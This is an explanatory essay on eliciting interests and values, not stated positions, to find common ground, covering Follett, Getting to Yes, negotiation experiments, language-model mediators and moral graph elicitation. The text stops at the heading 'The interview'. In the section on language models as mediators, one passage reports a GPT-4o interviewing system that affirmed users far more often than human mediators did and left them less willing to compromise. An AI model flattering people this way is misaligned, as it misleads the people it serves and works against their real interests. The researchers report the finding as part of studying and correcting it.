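# Eliciting underlying values instead of stated positions to find common ground

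## What a position, an interest and a value are

To elicit underlying values, a mediator, an interviewer or a language model (the text-generating program behind a chatbot) asks opponents why they want what they want, in the hope that their reasons conflict less than their demands. Roger Fisher and William Ury's 1981 negotiation handbook, *Getting to Yes*, made it a principle to look for the interests behind positions. In moral graph elicitation, a more recent method, a language model interviews people about their values, and the participants then judge which values are wiser.

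These methods distinguish "what she really wants" from "what really matters to her", although the two phrases mean much the same thing in everyday talk. A mediator who asks about the first and an interviewer who asks about the second can reach quite different conclusions.

### Positions and interests

A position is what a person says should be done or decided. "Ban phones in school" is a position now debated in the United States. According to Pew Research Center's *More Americans now support than oppose all-day school cellphone bans* (2026), 77% of adults favour keeping middle and high school students off their phones in class. Only 48% support a ban for the whole school day, and 43% oppose it.

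A position is the answer someone gives, without the reason for it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences, meaning rankings of options, have the same limitation because they record what someone chose but not why. A person might rank career above relationships out of ambition or because of pressure from others, and the ranking would look the same. A slogan such as "Family Values" is also ambiguous, since it can stand for a worked-out view of child welfare or signal loyalty to one side.

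An interest is a need, want or fear behind a position, and other arrangements might serve it too. In the Program on Negotiation's *Principled Negotiation*, an introductory guide from Harvard Law School, two siblings quarrel over their parents' anniversary party. One insists on a restaurant because they have no time to prepare a party, and the other insists on hosting at home because they are worried about the cost. They settle on an affordable restaurant. The sibling who wanted the party at home gives up that position but loses nothing important, because they only wanted to host it there to save money.

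Suppose Anna and Martin have children at the same school, which is considering a ban on phones. Anna supports the ban and Martin opposes it. When a mediator asks what each of them needs, Anna says she wants phones to stop interrupting lessons. Martin says he wants to be able to reach his daughter after school because she takes the bus home alone. The school can meet both needs by locking phones away before lessons start and returning them at the end of the day. Neither parent has to change their views for this to work.

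Real parents give reasons much like these. In Pew Research Center's *Most Americans back cellphone bans during class, but fewer support all-day restrictions* (2024), 91% of supporters of a classroom ban named fewer distractions as a major reason, and 60% of opponents named a parent's need to reach their child. The arrangement is also realistic. Isthmus' *Madison school board under pressure* describes a draft rule in Madison, Wisconsin, under which elementary and middle school pupils would store their phones at the start of the day and collect them after classes.

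Anna and Martin's case is an easy one, however. Pew's respondents chose the reason that parents should be able to reach their child "when needed", which includes noon as well as four o'clock. A phone in a locker doesn't help a parent who fears an emergency at noon. In their research review *Cell Phone Policies in Schools*, Prinstein and Evans (2026) recommend that schools tell families which channels they can use for legitimate contact during the day. That would serve the same interest without a phone in any pupil's pocket. The need for contact counts as an interest because it can be met in several ways, and a phone is only one of them.

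### Values

A value is something a person considers worth honouring for its own sake. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), which introduced moral graph elicitation, starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". In its example, someone is choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend. The restaurant has to be open, and it has to allow the intimacy that the person values in friendship. Both are criteria, but only the intimacy is a value, because the opening hours matter only as a means to having the dinner.

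Klingefjord and colleagues then define a value more narrowly for their method, as a set of things a person attends to when making a certain kind of choice and regards attending to as part of living well. A single word such as "freedom" is therefore too vague to count. When they asked people how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who was considering an abortion, one criterion was whether the adviser could encourage her to make her own choice without pushing any other agenda. They classify "pro-choice" as a rule rather than a value.

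The line between instrumental and intrinsic is a bit vague, but the joining words offer a rough test. Edelman and colleagues give the examples of someone who puts health first *in order to* be present for their children, and someone for whom family matters *as part of* a flourishing life. "In order to" suggests an interest, since something else might achieve the same end, while "as part of" suggests a value.

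Negotiators do not always distinguish interests from values. The Program on Negotiation describes interests as needs, motivations and concerns, which includes values, since a value is a motivation. The distinction is still useful in practice because a substitute can completely satisfy an interest, while a person offered a substitute for a value may feel that nobody has listened.

Suppose an interviewer asks Anna and Martin what they try to honour when they make such decisions at home. Anna says that nobody at her table looks at a screen while someone is talking. To her, treating people decently means giving them attention when they are present. Martin gave his daughter the phone so she would learn to handle it, and he thinks trusting a child with responsibility is part of being a good parent.

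| | Anna | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Ban phones in school | Let pupils keep their phones |
| Interest | Undisturbed lessons | Reaching his daughter after school |
| Value | Giving attention to the people present | Trusting a child with responsibility |

Campaigners and parents talk this way too. In FOX 9's *Minnesota cell phone ban in schools*, an advocate of all-day bans wants seven uninterrupted hours for pupils to be present with their classmates and teachers. In CBS News' *Parents frustrated with extended cellphone policy at Birmingham Public School District*, a mother in Michigan objects to a lunchtime ban because she sees it as distrust of a high school senior who already has a job.

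That mother's complaint points to a weakness in Anna and Martin's bargain. The locked cupboard serves Martin's interest, because his daughter has her phone back in time for the bus. But it conflicts with his value, because all day the school has treated her as someone who cannot be trusted with it. If he resents the rule a year later, the mediator who asked only about his needs will not know why.

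Talking about values could lead Anna and Martin to a shared aim. Anna would not be satisfied if her son paid attention only when an adult had taken the distraction away. Martin wants his daughter to have the phone partly so that she learns when to put it down. Both might therefore agree that children should learn to control their own attention, and each might care about this more than about the rule.

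It does not determine what the school should do. Anna can argue that children acquire the habit in a place without phones, and Martin can argue that nobody learns to resist a phone locked in a cupboard. Part of their remaining disagreement is about facts that research has not yet settled. Prinstein and Evans find that current evidence offers little insight into whether all-day bans work better than bans during lessons only, and that the effects on pupils' social and psychological functioning are largely unstudied. Better evidence would narrow the disagreement but might not end it, because Anna and Martin could agree on every fact and still differ over how many disturbed lessons to accept so that pupils can practise self-control.

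### Restatements

Someone else put the phrase "govern their own attention" to the parents, neither of whom had used it. A restatement is a mediator's, interviewer's or model's wording of a person's interest or value, based on what the person said. In ordinary mediation, it may be just a sentence the mediator says back. In moral graph elicitation, it is a values card, a short text with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to. The language model writes the card after the interview and shows it to the participant for approval.

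A small change in wording can change what an interest or a value covers. Suppose Martin told the mediator that he wanted to reach his daughter "if something goes wrong", with the bus as his example, and the mediator wrote down "after school". If he was also thinking of her asthma, the bargain rests on a mistake, and he may not notice it until she has an attack at noon. His value can also be recorded too broadly. Perhaps he meant that he trusts his own daughter, who is careful. A card that reads "trust children with responsibility" would commit him to trusting Anna's son as well.

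Fidelity is how well a restatement preserves what the person meant, including its scope and its claims about other people. The person's approval is some evidence of fidelity, but people can agree to things they would not have said. Edelman and colleagues raise this worry about systems that gather values as free text, because after a long exchange with a model it becomes hard to tell what users would have reported themselves from what the model suggested and they accepted. The same doubt applies to a card that a model has drafted.

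### Four meanings of "common ground"

Common ground is anything both opponents accept. Reports of it can mean at least four things, and a person can have any one without the others.

Opponents may accept the same outcome for different reasons. Anna and Martin both agree to the cupboard, she for the sake of the lessons and he because of the bus. Agreement on a rule therefore shows little about the reasons behind it. In a 2024 Pew Research Center poll, half of those who supported a classroom ban said reducing cheating was a major reason, and half did not.

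They may hold the same value, but this is harder to establish than it sounds because one word can cover several values. Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards for "honesty". One is about attending to the limits of one's evidence, another is about how a listener might misread one's words, and the third is about whether speech fits an inner sense of what is true. Two people who care about honesty could therefore consider different things when they decide what to say.

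They may also rank values in the same way. Martin surely cares about attention, since he would not want his daughter to scroll through dinner, and Anna has nothing against trust. If they share both values, they still have to agree on which should take priority in a school canteen at lunchtime. Public disputes often have this form. Edelman and colleagues describe one person who defends free speech because it helps a society to find the truth, and another who would limit harmful speech for the sake of dignity and safety. Plenty of people care about all three and still disagree about whether to limit speech.

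Finally, opponents may agree that a procedure is fair, so that whoever loses a vote accepts the result. In the Michigan district, according to CBS News, some parents complained that the board had voted in July, when few people attend, and some said the choice belonged to parents, not the board. A better storage scheme would not answer that objection, because the objection is about who decides.

The political theorists Dryzek and Niemeyer make a related distinction in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006). They argue that people can keep their differing values, beliefs and preferences and still reach agreement at a higher level, which they call meta-consensus. On their account, a community that kept disagreeing about phones might still have found common ground at that higher level.

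### Four views and where they part

There are four main views on how to handle a dispute like Anna and Martin's. Negotiators in the tradition of Fisher and Ury think opponents should focus on the interests behind their positions, because a new arrangement can often serve both sides where splitting the difference would serve neither. Advocates of moral graph elicitation think a careful interview can bring out people's values, and that people who disagree about what to do will often agree on which values are wiser in a given situation. Others want opponents to agree on outcomes and leave their reasons aside, since people can accept the same rule while rejecting each other's reasons for it. Still others think people should be taken at their word, because a stated position is a claim that deserves an answer, and anyone who looks for something behind it may replace it with something more convenient.

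They part on four questions:

- Do people have settled values for an interviewer to find, or do they form them partly in the course of answering?
- Is the restated value still the person's own, or has it become the work of whoever designed the interview?
- Do people share values more widely than positions, and when they do, does that decide anything about what should be done?
- Does raising values help opponents to settle, or would they settle sooner by leaving values out of it?

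## The case for looking behind positions to interests

The idea that opposed demands can rest on compatible needs is more than fifty years older than Fisher and Ury's handbook.

### Mary Parker Follett and the library window

In *Constructive Conflict* (1925), the American management thinker Mary Parker Follett described three ways of dealing with conflict. In domination, one side wins. In compromise, each side gives up part of what it wants so that work can go on. In integration, the two sides find a solution that satisfies both their desires, so neither has to sacrifice anything.

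Follett's example came from a small room in the Harvard library. Another reader wanted the window open and Follett wanted it shut, so they opened the window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. Follett only wanted to keep the north wind off herself, and the other reader wanted more air and did not mind which window it came through. A compromise on a half-open window would have left Follett with some of the draught and the other reader with too little air.

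Follett argued that compromise encourages people to hide what they want, because anyone who expects to be bargained down will ask for too much. In a Massachusetts wage dispute, the lowest-paid girls in the industry earned about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could take that figure seriously, so the employers still did not know what the girls thought they should earn. Follett also argued that compromise does not last, since people who have given up part of a desire will later try to get the whole of it. She offered no evidence for this beyond inviting her audience to watch industrial and international disputes.

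Her remedy was to bring everything into the open. An employer, she said, has to find "the real demand as against the demand put forward". She compared this to a psychiatrist uncovering a patient's inner conflict, and added that people sometimes hide their motives and sometimes don't know them. This goes well beyond the library story, where the other reader could say that the room was stuffy. A worker is in a much weaker position to correct an employer who thinks he has discovered her unconscious motive.

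### The method in *Getting to Yes*

The Kluwer Mediation Blog points out that Fisher and Ury thank Follett in their acknowledgements for her tale of "two men quarrelling in a library", although one of the two was Follett herself. Fisher and Ury turned her idea into a procedure that negotiators could learn, and Bruce Patton joined them as co-author for the later editions.

The negotiator first asks "why?". The casebook chapter *Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation* (Folberg, Golann et al., 2010) stresses that she should ask to understand, without challenging the other person to justify the position. Fisher and Ury add a second question, "why not?". The negotiator works out what decision the other side thinks she is asking for, then considers which of its interests keep it from agreeing. When Anna asks for a ban, Martin may hear a request to be out of his daughter's reach for seven hours.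 Once Anna sees this, his refusal looks less like indifference to lessons.

Next, the negotiator lists the interests on both sides, and there are usually several. Folberg and colleagues describe economic interests as well as interests in keeping up a relationship, being respected, and having a fair process, which includes the chance to tell one's story. Talks often begin with money and fail because nobody attends to the other interests. The Michigan parents who complained that their board had voted in July had an interest in a fair process. Fisher and Ury take a broad view of interests, counting "control over one's life" among the basic human needs. Chris Provis later objected that positions and interests cannot always be told apart.

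The parties then invent options before they choose among them. Fisher and Ury separate the two stages because negotiators tend to stop at the first acceptable deal, and people offer fewer ideas when someone judges each one as it comes up. The Program on Negotiation gives the example of a job candidate who wants a higher salary from an employer with a tight budget. The two sides might consider fewer days of holiday in return for more pay, a signing bonus, a performance bonus, or a later salary review.

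Some conflict of interests usually remains, and Fisher and Ury recommend resolving it with objective criteria, which are standards that do not depend on what either side wants. For example, an insurer and the owner of a wrecked car can agree to use the price in a published guide instead of arguing about the payment for weeks. Fisher and Ury also advise each party to compare any proposed deal with its "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA, which is the best result it could get without the other party, and to walk away if every proposal is worse.

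### Sinai

Fisher and Ury's best-known example is the dispute between Egypt and Israel over the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. For years, negotiators drew different boundary lines across it. Every line gave one country land that the other wanted, so the dispute looked like a contest over territory alone.

Egypt and Israel wanted Sinai for different reasons. In David Lax and James Sebenius's account, which Folberg and colleagues excerpt, Egypt cared a great deal about sovereignty, while Israel was mainly concerned with its security. A boundary line settles both matters at once, because the country that gets a strip of desert can raise its flag and station tanks there. At Camp David in 1978, the negotiators dealt with sovereignty and security separately. Egypt would get Sinai back but keep its forces out of a large zone there. A peace treaty followed in 1979.

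The "why not?" question is useful here too. Israel had kept the land because it did not want Egyptian tanks near its border, and a demilitarised zone dealt with that fear. The American mediators also used what Fisher and Ury call the one-text procedure. The mediator asks both sides about their interests, writes a draft and revises it in response to their criticisms, so neither side has to accept a proposal from its opponent.

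The Sinai case shows that incompatible positions can rest on compatible interests, even between countries that have fought several wars. It is weaker evidence that asking about interests brought peace, because Fisher and Ury chose a case that had ended well and other things contributed to the result. The United States supported the treaty with a great deal of aid, and Israel gave up something it wanted, the settlements it had built in Sinai.

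### Substitutes and trades

Asking about interests can help in two different ways, and the method's admirers often run them together.

One way to satisfy both sides is to find a substitute, as Follett and the other reader did when they opened a window in the next room. People can do this only if they know the reason for the demand. Nobody who knew only that one reader wanted the window open and the other wanted it shut would have thought of the next room. Negotiation teachers tell a similar story about two sisters who quarrel over the last orange until they learn that one wants the juice and the other wants the rind for a cake.

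The other way is to trade. When a dispute covers several issues and the parties rank them differently, each can give way on the issue it cares less about. Suppose Anna and Martin's school has to set one phone rule for lessons and another for the lunch break. Anna values phone-free lessons at 8 points and phone-free lunches at 2. Martin values having phones in lessons at 2 points and having them at lunch at 8. They could ban phones in half the lessons and half the lunch breaks, or each could have their way on the issue they care about more.

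| Agreement | Anna | Martin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 10 |
| Ban phones in lessons, allow them at lunch | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Allow phones in lessons, ban them at lunch | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Each parent gets three points fewer from splitting than from trading, even though splitting looks fair. To find the trade, each needs to know how the other ranks the two issues, but not why. The trade would be the same whether Martin wants phones at lunch for his daughter's safety or because he thinks children need practice.

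The trade also depends on Anna and Martin having different priorities. If Martin came to share Anna's ranking, so that both gave lessons 8 points and lunch 2, their combined points would total 10 however they divided the two issues, and they would gain nothing by trading. The common ground they reach through a trade is therefore agreement on an outcome, which is different from the shared values that some people hope to discover between opponents.

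Asking why Egypt and Israel each wanted the Sinai split the question of where to draw the boundary into two issues, whose flag would fly there and where troops could be stationed. Each country could then give way on the issue that mattered less to it.

Parties can also use their different expectations to reach a deal. Lax and Sebenius describe a singer who wanted a higher fee than the owner of a concert hall would pay. The singer expected a full house, while the owner expected to fill half the seats. They agreed on a modest fee plus a percentage of ticket sales, which the singer expected to pay more than the owner did.

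### Evidence from the laboratory

Psychologists have found that many people don't look for deals that serve both sides' interests, so a method for finding them can help. In these studies, researchers usually have pairs of participants negotiate over several issues, assign points to each possible result, and compare the pair's total with what it could have earned.

In two studies reported in *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) also asked what negotiators believed about the other side. Most began by assuming that its interests were completely opposed to their own, which researchers call the fixed-pie or fixed-sum assumption. In the school example, Anna would assume that Martin cares most about lessons because she does, and so would never propose the trade. Thompson and Hastie's *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* reports the same assumption in negotiators'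 numerical estimates, ratings and what they said when thinking aloud.

A substantial number of participants also failed to notice when both sides wanted exactly the same thing on an issue, and settled for something neither preferred. This error was unrelated to the fixed-sum assumption, so correcting one may not correct the other.

Most of the learning took place in the first few minutes, and negotiators who learned early earned more than those who learned late. This suggests that knowing the other side's interests helps negotiators earn more, but doesn't prove it, because a skilled negotiator might both read people well and bargain well. Thompson (1991), in *Information exchange in negotiation*, tested the idea more directly by instructing negotiators to provide or seek information about interests. In one experiment, both members of a pair received the same instruction. In another, only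 one member received an instruction. Both giving and seeking information made judgments of the other side more accurate and improved joint results, even when only one person did it. Those who gave information earned no less for themselves.

This is the best laboratory support for Fisher and Ury's advice, since the instruction came before the improvement. It also suggests that one willing parent could be enough to get Anna and Martin started. Without such instruction, however, people do not always share information. In *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation* (1997), pairs with cooperative motives reached settlements by exchanging information, while pairs in which each person looked out for themselves shared little.

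Negotiators who distrust each other can also find a trade by making offers that cover several issues at once, which Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021) studied in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*. If Anna proposes phone-free lessons with phones at lunch, and then the reverse, Martin's reactions will show her what he cares about even if he doesn't tell her. Earlier studies of how often negotiators chose to make such offers had mixed results, but in Yao and colleagues' meta-analysis, frequent use predicted higher joint gains even after they controlled for information sharing. In their other two studies, negotiators with little trust made more of these offers than trusting ones did. The offers worked best for people who looked at how the parts of a package fitted together.

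Yao and colleagues also cite work from 1981 in which some negotiators found good trades by trial and error, without understanding the other side's priorities. High joint gains therefore do not prove that anyone has uncovered an interest. They are evidence that trading helps, but only sometimes that asking people why they hold their positions helps.

The findings may also depend on who negotiates. In *Negotiation Strategy*, Brett, Ramirez-Marin and Galoni (2021) pooled 3,899 negotiations from 76 samples. They found that strategy, as researchers currently define and measure it, predicted joint gains in Western samples but not significantly in samples from East Asia, South Asia and the Middle East. According to a summary by Carnegie Mellon University, people who negotiate in pairs hold the fixed-pie assumption more strongly than people in larger groups. Most of the laboratory evidence comes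 from pairs, so a school board facing a dozen factions may have less of this mistake to correct.

These experiments also assign points to things that people can divide or exchange. Conflicts over values need separate experiments, because participants may refuse to assign points to what they are defending.

### What is left to divide

In 1984 the law professor James White reviewed *Getting to Yes*, and Fisher published a reply; Folberg and colleagues reprint parts of both. White agreed that too many negotiators are bad at finding solutions that help both sides, and thought the book could help them improve. But he complained that it almost ignores "distributional bargaining", in which one side's gain is the other's loss. He considered this the most demanding part of nearly every negotiation, and thought it naive to believe that a clever negotiator can turn all of it into joint problem solving.

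The school example shows why people may still compete after learning each other's interests. Suppose Anna has told Martin how she ranks the two issues. He now knows that the trade would leave her better off than an even split, so she could concede something and still come out ahead. He pretends to care about lessons as much as she does, and holds out for phones in a quarter of them. If she agrees, she gets 6 points and he gets 8.5. That still beats the 5 points she would get from an even split, so she may well accept. Compared with the trade, Martin has gained half a point and Anna has lost two, and he could do this because she was open with him.

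White was just as doubtful about objective criteria. He wrote that every able negotiator gives reasons for a position, and that most of these are rationalisations. In a million-dollar personal injury suit, no published guide gives the price of the injury, but a good plaintiff's lawyer can make an unanswerable question look as if it had a precise answer.

Fisher replied that White was more concerned with how the world is, while he was concerned with what intelligent people ought to do. He accepted that students should learn about bluffing and hard bargaining because they will meet both. But he thought White had overlooked that even opponents who want opposite things share an interest in resolving the matter quickly and amicably, so they can work together on choosing a process. Fisher saw the central task of negotiation as finding the best way to decide who gets the last dollar.

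This is a good answer to the charge that the method has nothing to offer when the parties are dividing a fixed amount. But it shifts Fisher's goal from an outcome that suits both sides to a procedure that both accept. Parents who will meet at the school gate for years have reason to want such a procedure. A party that expects to win by hard bargaining has much less reason, and may fight over the procedure as it would have fought over the money. The owner of a wrecked car, for example, will want the standard that gives the higher figure, and the insurer will want the one that gives the lower. White was right that the parties still have to divide the amount, and Fisher was right that some ways of doing so are better than others. A year later, in reply to another critic, Fisher conceded that the book probably overstated its case against bargaining over positions.

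White described negotiations that begin with cooperation and come to hard bargaining later. Lax and Sebenius went further, arguing that nobody can separate the two, because the openness that helps people find a good deal also exposes them to exploitation. Even a shared interest can be exploited. In their example, a divorcing husband and wife both think that she should have custody of their child. The husband "suddenly" discovers strong parental feelings, then concedes custody in return for paying less alimony. A mediator who asked him why he wanted custody would have heard a moving but false answer.

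This seems to conflict with Thompson's finding that people who gave information did not suffer for it. The law professor Gerald Wetlaufer helps explain the difference in a 1996 article that Folberg and colleagues also excerpt. He argues that negotiators can have a selfish reason to be truthful about which issues matter most to them, since that is how they find trades, but no such reason to reveal the worst deal they would accept. Anna could safely have told Martin that lessons mattered more to her than lunch, but it was a mistake to let him see how much she would concede.

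Wetlaufer also thought that opportunities to enlarge the pie were rarer than advocates claimed. The singer's contract was in effect a bet on ticket sales. Both parties were pleased when they signed it, but one of them had to be wrong about the audience and would end up with less than he expected. Wetlaufer still saw a case for honesty in negotiation, but he thought it was partly ethical, because the prospect of a better deal was not enough to justify honesty.

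### Language models as mediators

Asking about interests takes time that many mediators do not have. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive conversations with the parties before the first session in civil cases, and 61% did so in family cases. A language model could hold these conversations with all the parties at once. Some studies, such as *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), have simulated whole disputes with models in every role, which is inexpensive but cannot show how people would respond. Two trials from 2026 used human participants.

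Bergen and Kraus built a system on OpenAI's GPT-4o that interviews one party before a negotiation. One part conducts the conversation, another estimates what the person cares about, a third checks each message before the person sees it, and a fourth writes a report for a human mediator. They asked 38 students to imagine a dispute with two flatmates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty students talked to the system for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator.

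The system estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the mediators did, with an average error of 0.61 compared with 0.95. Afterwards, students in both groups trusted their mediator more and were more confident that the negotiation would end well for everyone. Neither group felt significantly better prepared to see the dispute from the flatmates' side.

The system also agreed with people too much. About 37% of its messages contained some affirmation, compared with 19% of the human mediators'. Students who had talked to the system rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before the conversation, by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important, by 0.36 points. An interviewer who tells Martin that his concern is reasonable may understand his interests well and still send him into the meeting less willing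 to compromise. Bergen and Kraus then told the system to question vague answers and test unrealistic hopes. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to about 17%, although the rise in trust was no longer statistically significant. They did not compare the two versions in a single experiment, and none of the students went on to negotiate, so it remains unknown whether better estimates lead to better agreements.

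In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 participants each negotiated as an online seller with a buyer, played by GPT-4o, who believed he had received the wrong basketball jersey. The two sides argued over a refund, the bad reviews they had written of each other, and apologies. Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues. Some sellers then had an AI mediator running on versions of GPT-5, some had a human mediator recruited online, and some had no mediator.

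The buyer gave 57 points to a refund and only 14 to keeping his review of the seller online. The average seller gave 39 points to refusing the refund and 30 to having the review removed. If the seller gave a full refund and the buyer removed the review, the buyer would get 57 points and the seller about 30, while both would get nothing if either walked away. But the refund was still the most important issue for both sides, which is the kind of problem White raised.

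Hale and Gratch used another model to classify the messages and found that the AI mediator suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The suggestions also differed in quality. One human told the parties that both would have to compromise, while the AI proposed that the buyer either return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, or keep it for a partial refund, with both sides updating their reviews. The sellers' messages also became less angry, fearful or sad after the AI intervened, but not significantly so after human mediators did.

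The effect on the deals themselves was less clear. Compared with human mediation, AI mediation tended to produce higher joint scores the more the two sides' priorities differed, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). That comparison left out the sellers who had no mediator. Disputes ended without a deal in 47% of cases with the AI, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The human mediators were novices, so the trial shows little about how the AI would compare with a professional.

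More important for the case for interests, both kinds of mediator could see how the two sides had divided their points, so they did not have to ask about priorities. Hale and Gratch tested whether a model can use such information, and Bergen and Kraus tested whether a model can obtain it. Neither trial followed people from the first "why?" to a signed agreement. Sellers' rankings of the issues before and after the dispute also correlated only moderately (0.58), so some sellers may have been scored on goals they no longer had.

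Help from a model may also do less without a mediator. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) tested AI advisers, coaches and delegates in negotiations among several people. Groups with an adviser or a coach did about as well as groups without one. Delegates appeared to help a little, but the effect was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

In one of the failed disputes that Hale and Gratch reproduce, a human mediator suggested a refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and both sides agreed. With the money settled, they turned to the question of an apology. The buyer would not apologise unless the seller admitted a mistake, and the seller was angry that the buyer had posted a bad review without contacting them first. The seller said they did not negotiate with customers like this, and the buyer walked away.

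## The case for eliciting values and ranking them by wisdom

Substitutes and trades are little help when each side thinks the other has behaved badly, as that buyer and seller do. Moral graph elicitation instead starts from people's values and looks for common ground in a ranking of those values by how wise they are.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman designed the method as a fair way to decide how a chatbot should answer questions that divide the public, not to settle quarrels between individuals. OpenAI supported the work with a grant. Companies train chatbots by rewarding some answers over others, so someone has to choose which answers to reward. With this method, members of the public do so by saying what a chatbot should take into account. They answer separately online and don't have to meet or sign an agreement.

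### Strong evaluation

Martin may badly want to read his daughter's messages while she is asleep and still think it would be a shabby thing to do to her. The philosopher Charles Taylor called this kind of judgment "strong evaluation". A strong evaluator ranks desires as higher or lower, noble or base, and even a very strong desire can rank low. Martin doesn't judge his desires this way when he chooses lunch, which depends only on what he feels like eating.

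Taylor introduced the term "strong evaluation" in a 1976 paper, which he later revised as "What is Human Agency?", according to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*. He built on Harry Frankfurt's idea that people are distinctive because they can want to have a desire or to be rid of it. In Due Course's *Charles Taylor* explains that Taylor admired this idea but wanted to extend it. A smoker might want to lose the craving only because cigarettes are expensive, whereas a strong evaluator who wants to lose it thinks that being ruled by a craving is a poor way to live.

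Klingefjord and colleagues also use Taylor's account of moral learning. Suppose Martin thinks that trusting his daughter means leaving her alone with the phone. Then classmates bully her in a group chat, and she hides it from him for weeks. He comes to think that trust also means being someone she can turn to. Martin would say he now understands trust better. Taylor called such a change an "epistemic gain", because the new view corrects an error or omission in the old one.

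People can recognise a gain of this kind just by comparing the two views, without a supreme principle such as a rule that everyone should maximise happiness. This makes the idea attractive for a divided public. A Christian and an atheist who will never agree on the foundations of morality might still agree that Martin has learned something.

### More comprehensive values

Learning about one value is not enough to decide what to do when two values conflict. For such conflicts, Klingefjord and colleagues turn to the philosopher Ruth Chang. In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) asks how anyone can judge that one option is better "all things considered" when those things are as different as cost, health and taste.

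Chang answers that a more comprehensive value contains the competing values as parts and determines how much each counts. Suppose a university department has to choose between two philosophers. One is strikingly original but knows little history, and the other is unoriginal and knows slightly more history. Most people would choose the first. Chang thinks they are right because originality and historical sensitivity are both parts of philosophical talent, and a great deal of originality contributes more to it than a little extra history.

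Many of these comprehensive values have no name. Chang imagines two secretaries in 1950 comparing their bosses. They agree that demanding sexual favours from an employee is worse than treating predatory behaviour as an office joke, although they don't yet have the term "sexual harassment". On Chang's view, their judgments could be correct or mistaken even before the term existed.

Chang considers two rival explanations of what sets the relative weights of values. The first is that the values themselves determine their weights, as physical forces do when they meet. She objects that the same two values can have different weights in the same immediate circumstances, depending on what matters in the wider situation. The second is that a principle or purpose sets the weights. But she argues that the purpose of hiring the best philosopher gives no guidance to someone who has no idea what makes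 a philosopher good. If the purpose were simply a list of weights, two people who shared it could never disagree about the weights, but members of hiring committees plainly do.

Critics suspected that philosophers could stitch together a "Frankenstein value" to settle any conflict. Chang accepts that some values do not combine. For example, nobody can say whether a corkscrew's usefulness outweighs the beauty of an equation or the taste of sea urchin. Her test for a real comprehensive value is whether people can get the weights wrong. If a beauty-pageant judge gives 90% of the marks for poise in a swimsuit and others can say she has made a mistake, they have some underlying idea of what the contest is about. Chang admits she cannot explain what holds a value together, and offers the picture on a jigsaw puzzle as a metaphor. James Okapal challenges her case, including her claims about this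 unity, in *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values*.

In a companion essay, *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, Chang applies the idea to conflicts between morality and self-interest, such as whether to give a bonus to Oxfam or put it into a pension. She claims that each conflict with a rational answer has some comprehensive value behind it, but not that a single value resolves all of them. A person can choose correctly without thinking of that comprehensive value.

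For Anna and Martin, a value that covered both attention and trust might be helping a child to govern her own attention. The value would have to specify when each concern comes first, for example attention while a teacher is explaining something and trust on the bus home. A card with only the instruction "balance attention and trust" would not help Anna and Martin agree.

Klingefjord and colleagues combine Taylor's and Chang's ideas to define "wiser". One value is wiser than another for a person in a given context if she no longer needs the other once she has learned to choose by the first. The wiser value may clarify what was important in the other, or balance that with something else that matters. It need not be more general, since "Be good" is more general than Martin's view of trust but would not help him decide anything.

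Taylor describes a learner looking back on a change in his own outlook, and Chang explains what makes a judgment correct without claiming that the public will recognise it. Neither philosopher was describing a vote. Klingefjord and colleagues add the assumption that people can judge whether somebody else's change was an improvement, even if they have never been through it.

### Why they reject preferences, slogans and vote totals

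Klingefjord and colleagues think that preferences are a poor guide because people form them from the options they currently know about. If Anna has only heard of a total ban and no ban, her preference for the ban doesn't show what she would think of the locked cupboard. Goals have a similar weakness, since people often adopt a goal as a strategy for honouring some value and could have chosen another strategy.

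People's rules and slogans often leave out their reasons for holding them. When asked how a chatbot should advise the Christian girl considering an abortion, someone might say that she should follow the word of her religious leader. One criterion the interviews produced instead was whether the chatbot could help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial, from October 2023, makes the same criticism of the World Values Survey. The survey's questions to people around the world include whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith, but not what faith or science protects in their lives. Edelman and Klingefjord expect that answers to the second question would show much more agreement.

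Free text does not solve the problem either. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic published the results of an exercise in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Popular principles included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". People with opposite ideas of the right thing can both vote for the second principle, so its popularity is no evidence that they share a value.

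Klingefjord and colleagues object to voting even on well-defined values, for two reasons. First, values depend on context, and a vote total doesn't show which value suits a small town and which suits a family of twelve. Second, people learn, and a vote gives a view that someone is about to outgrow the same weight as the view she will hold afterwards. They call the result "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They also reject choosing values by cross-group endorsement, because the value that the most diverse groups approve of may be one that many of them would outgrow.

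They object to bargaining for a different reason. The parties have to tell each other which trade-offs they would accept, and this becomes unmanageable when millions of people have a stake. Their model is Wikipedia, where a crowd edits one shared work and ends up broadly approving of it. Working this way requires a way to tell how one person's contribution fits with another's, and they use judgments of wisdom to do this.

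The argument against voting depends on how accurate those judgments are. A method that relies on them should do better than a vote if participants can tell a gain in understanding from a change in fashion. Otherwise, it replaces a count of what people want with a less transparent count of what they find persuasive.

### The interview

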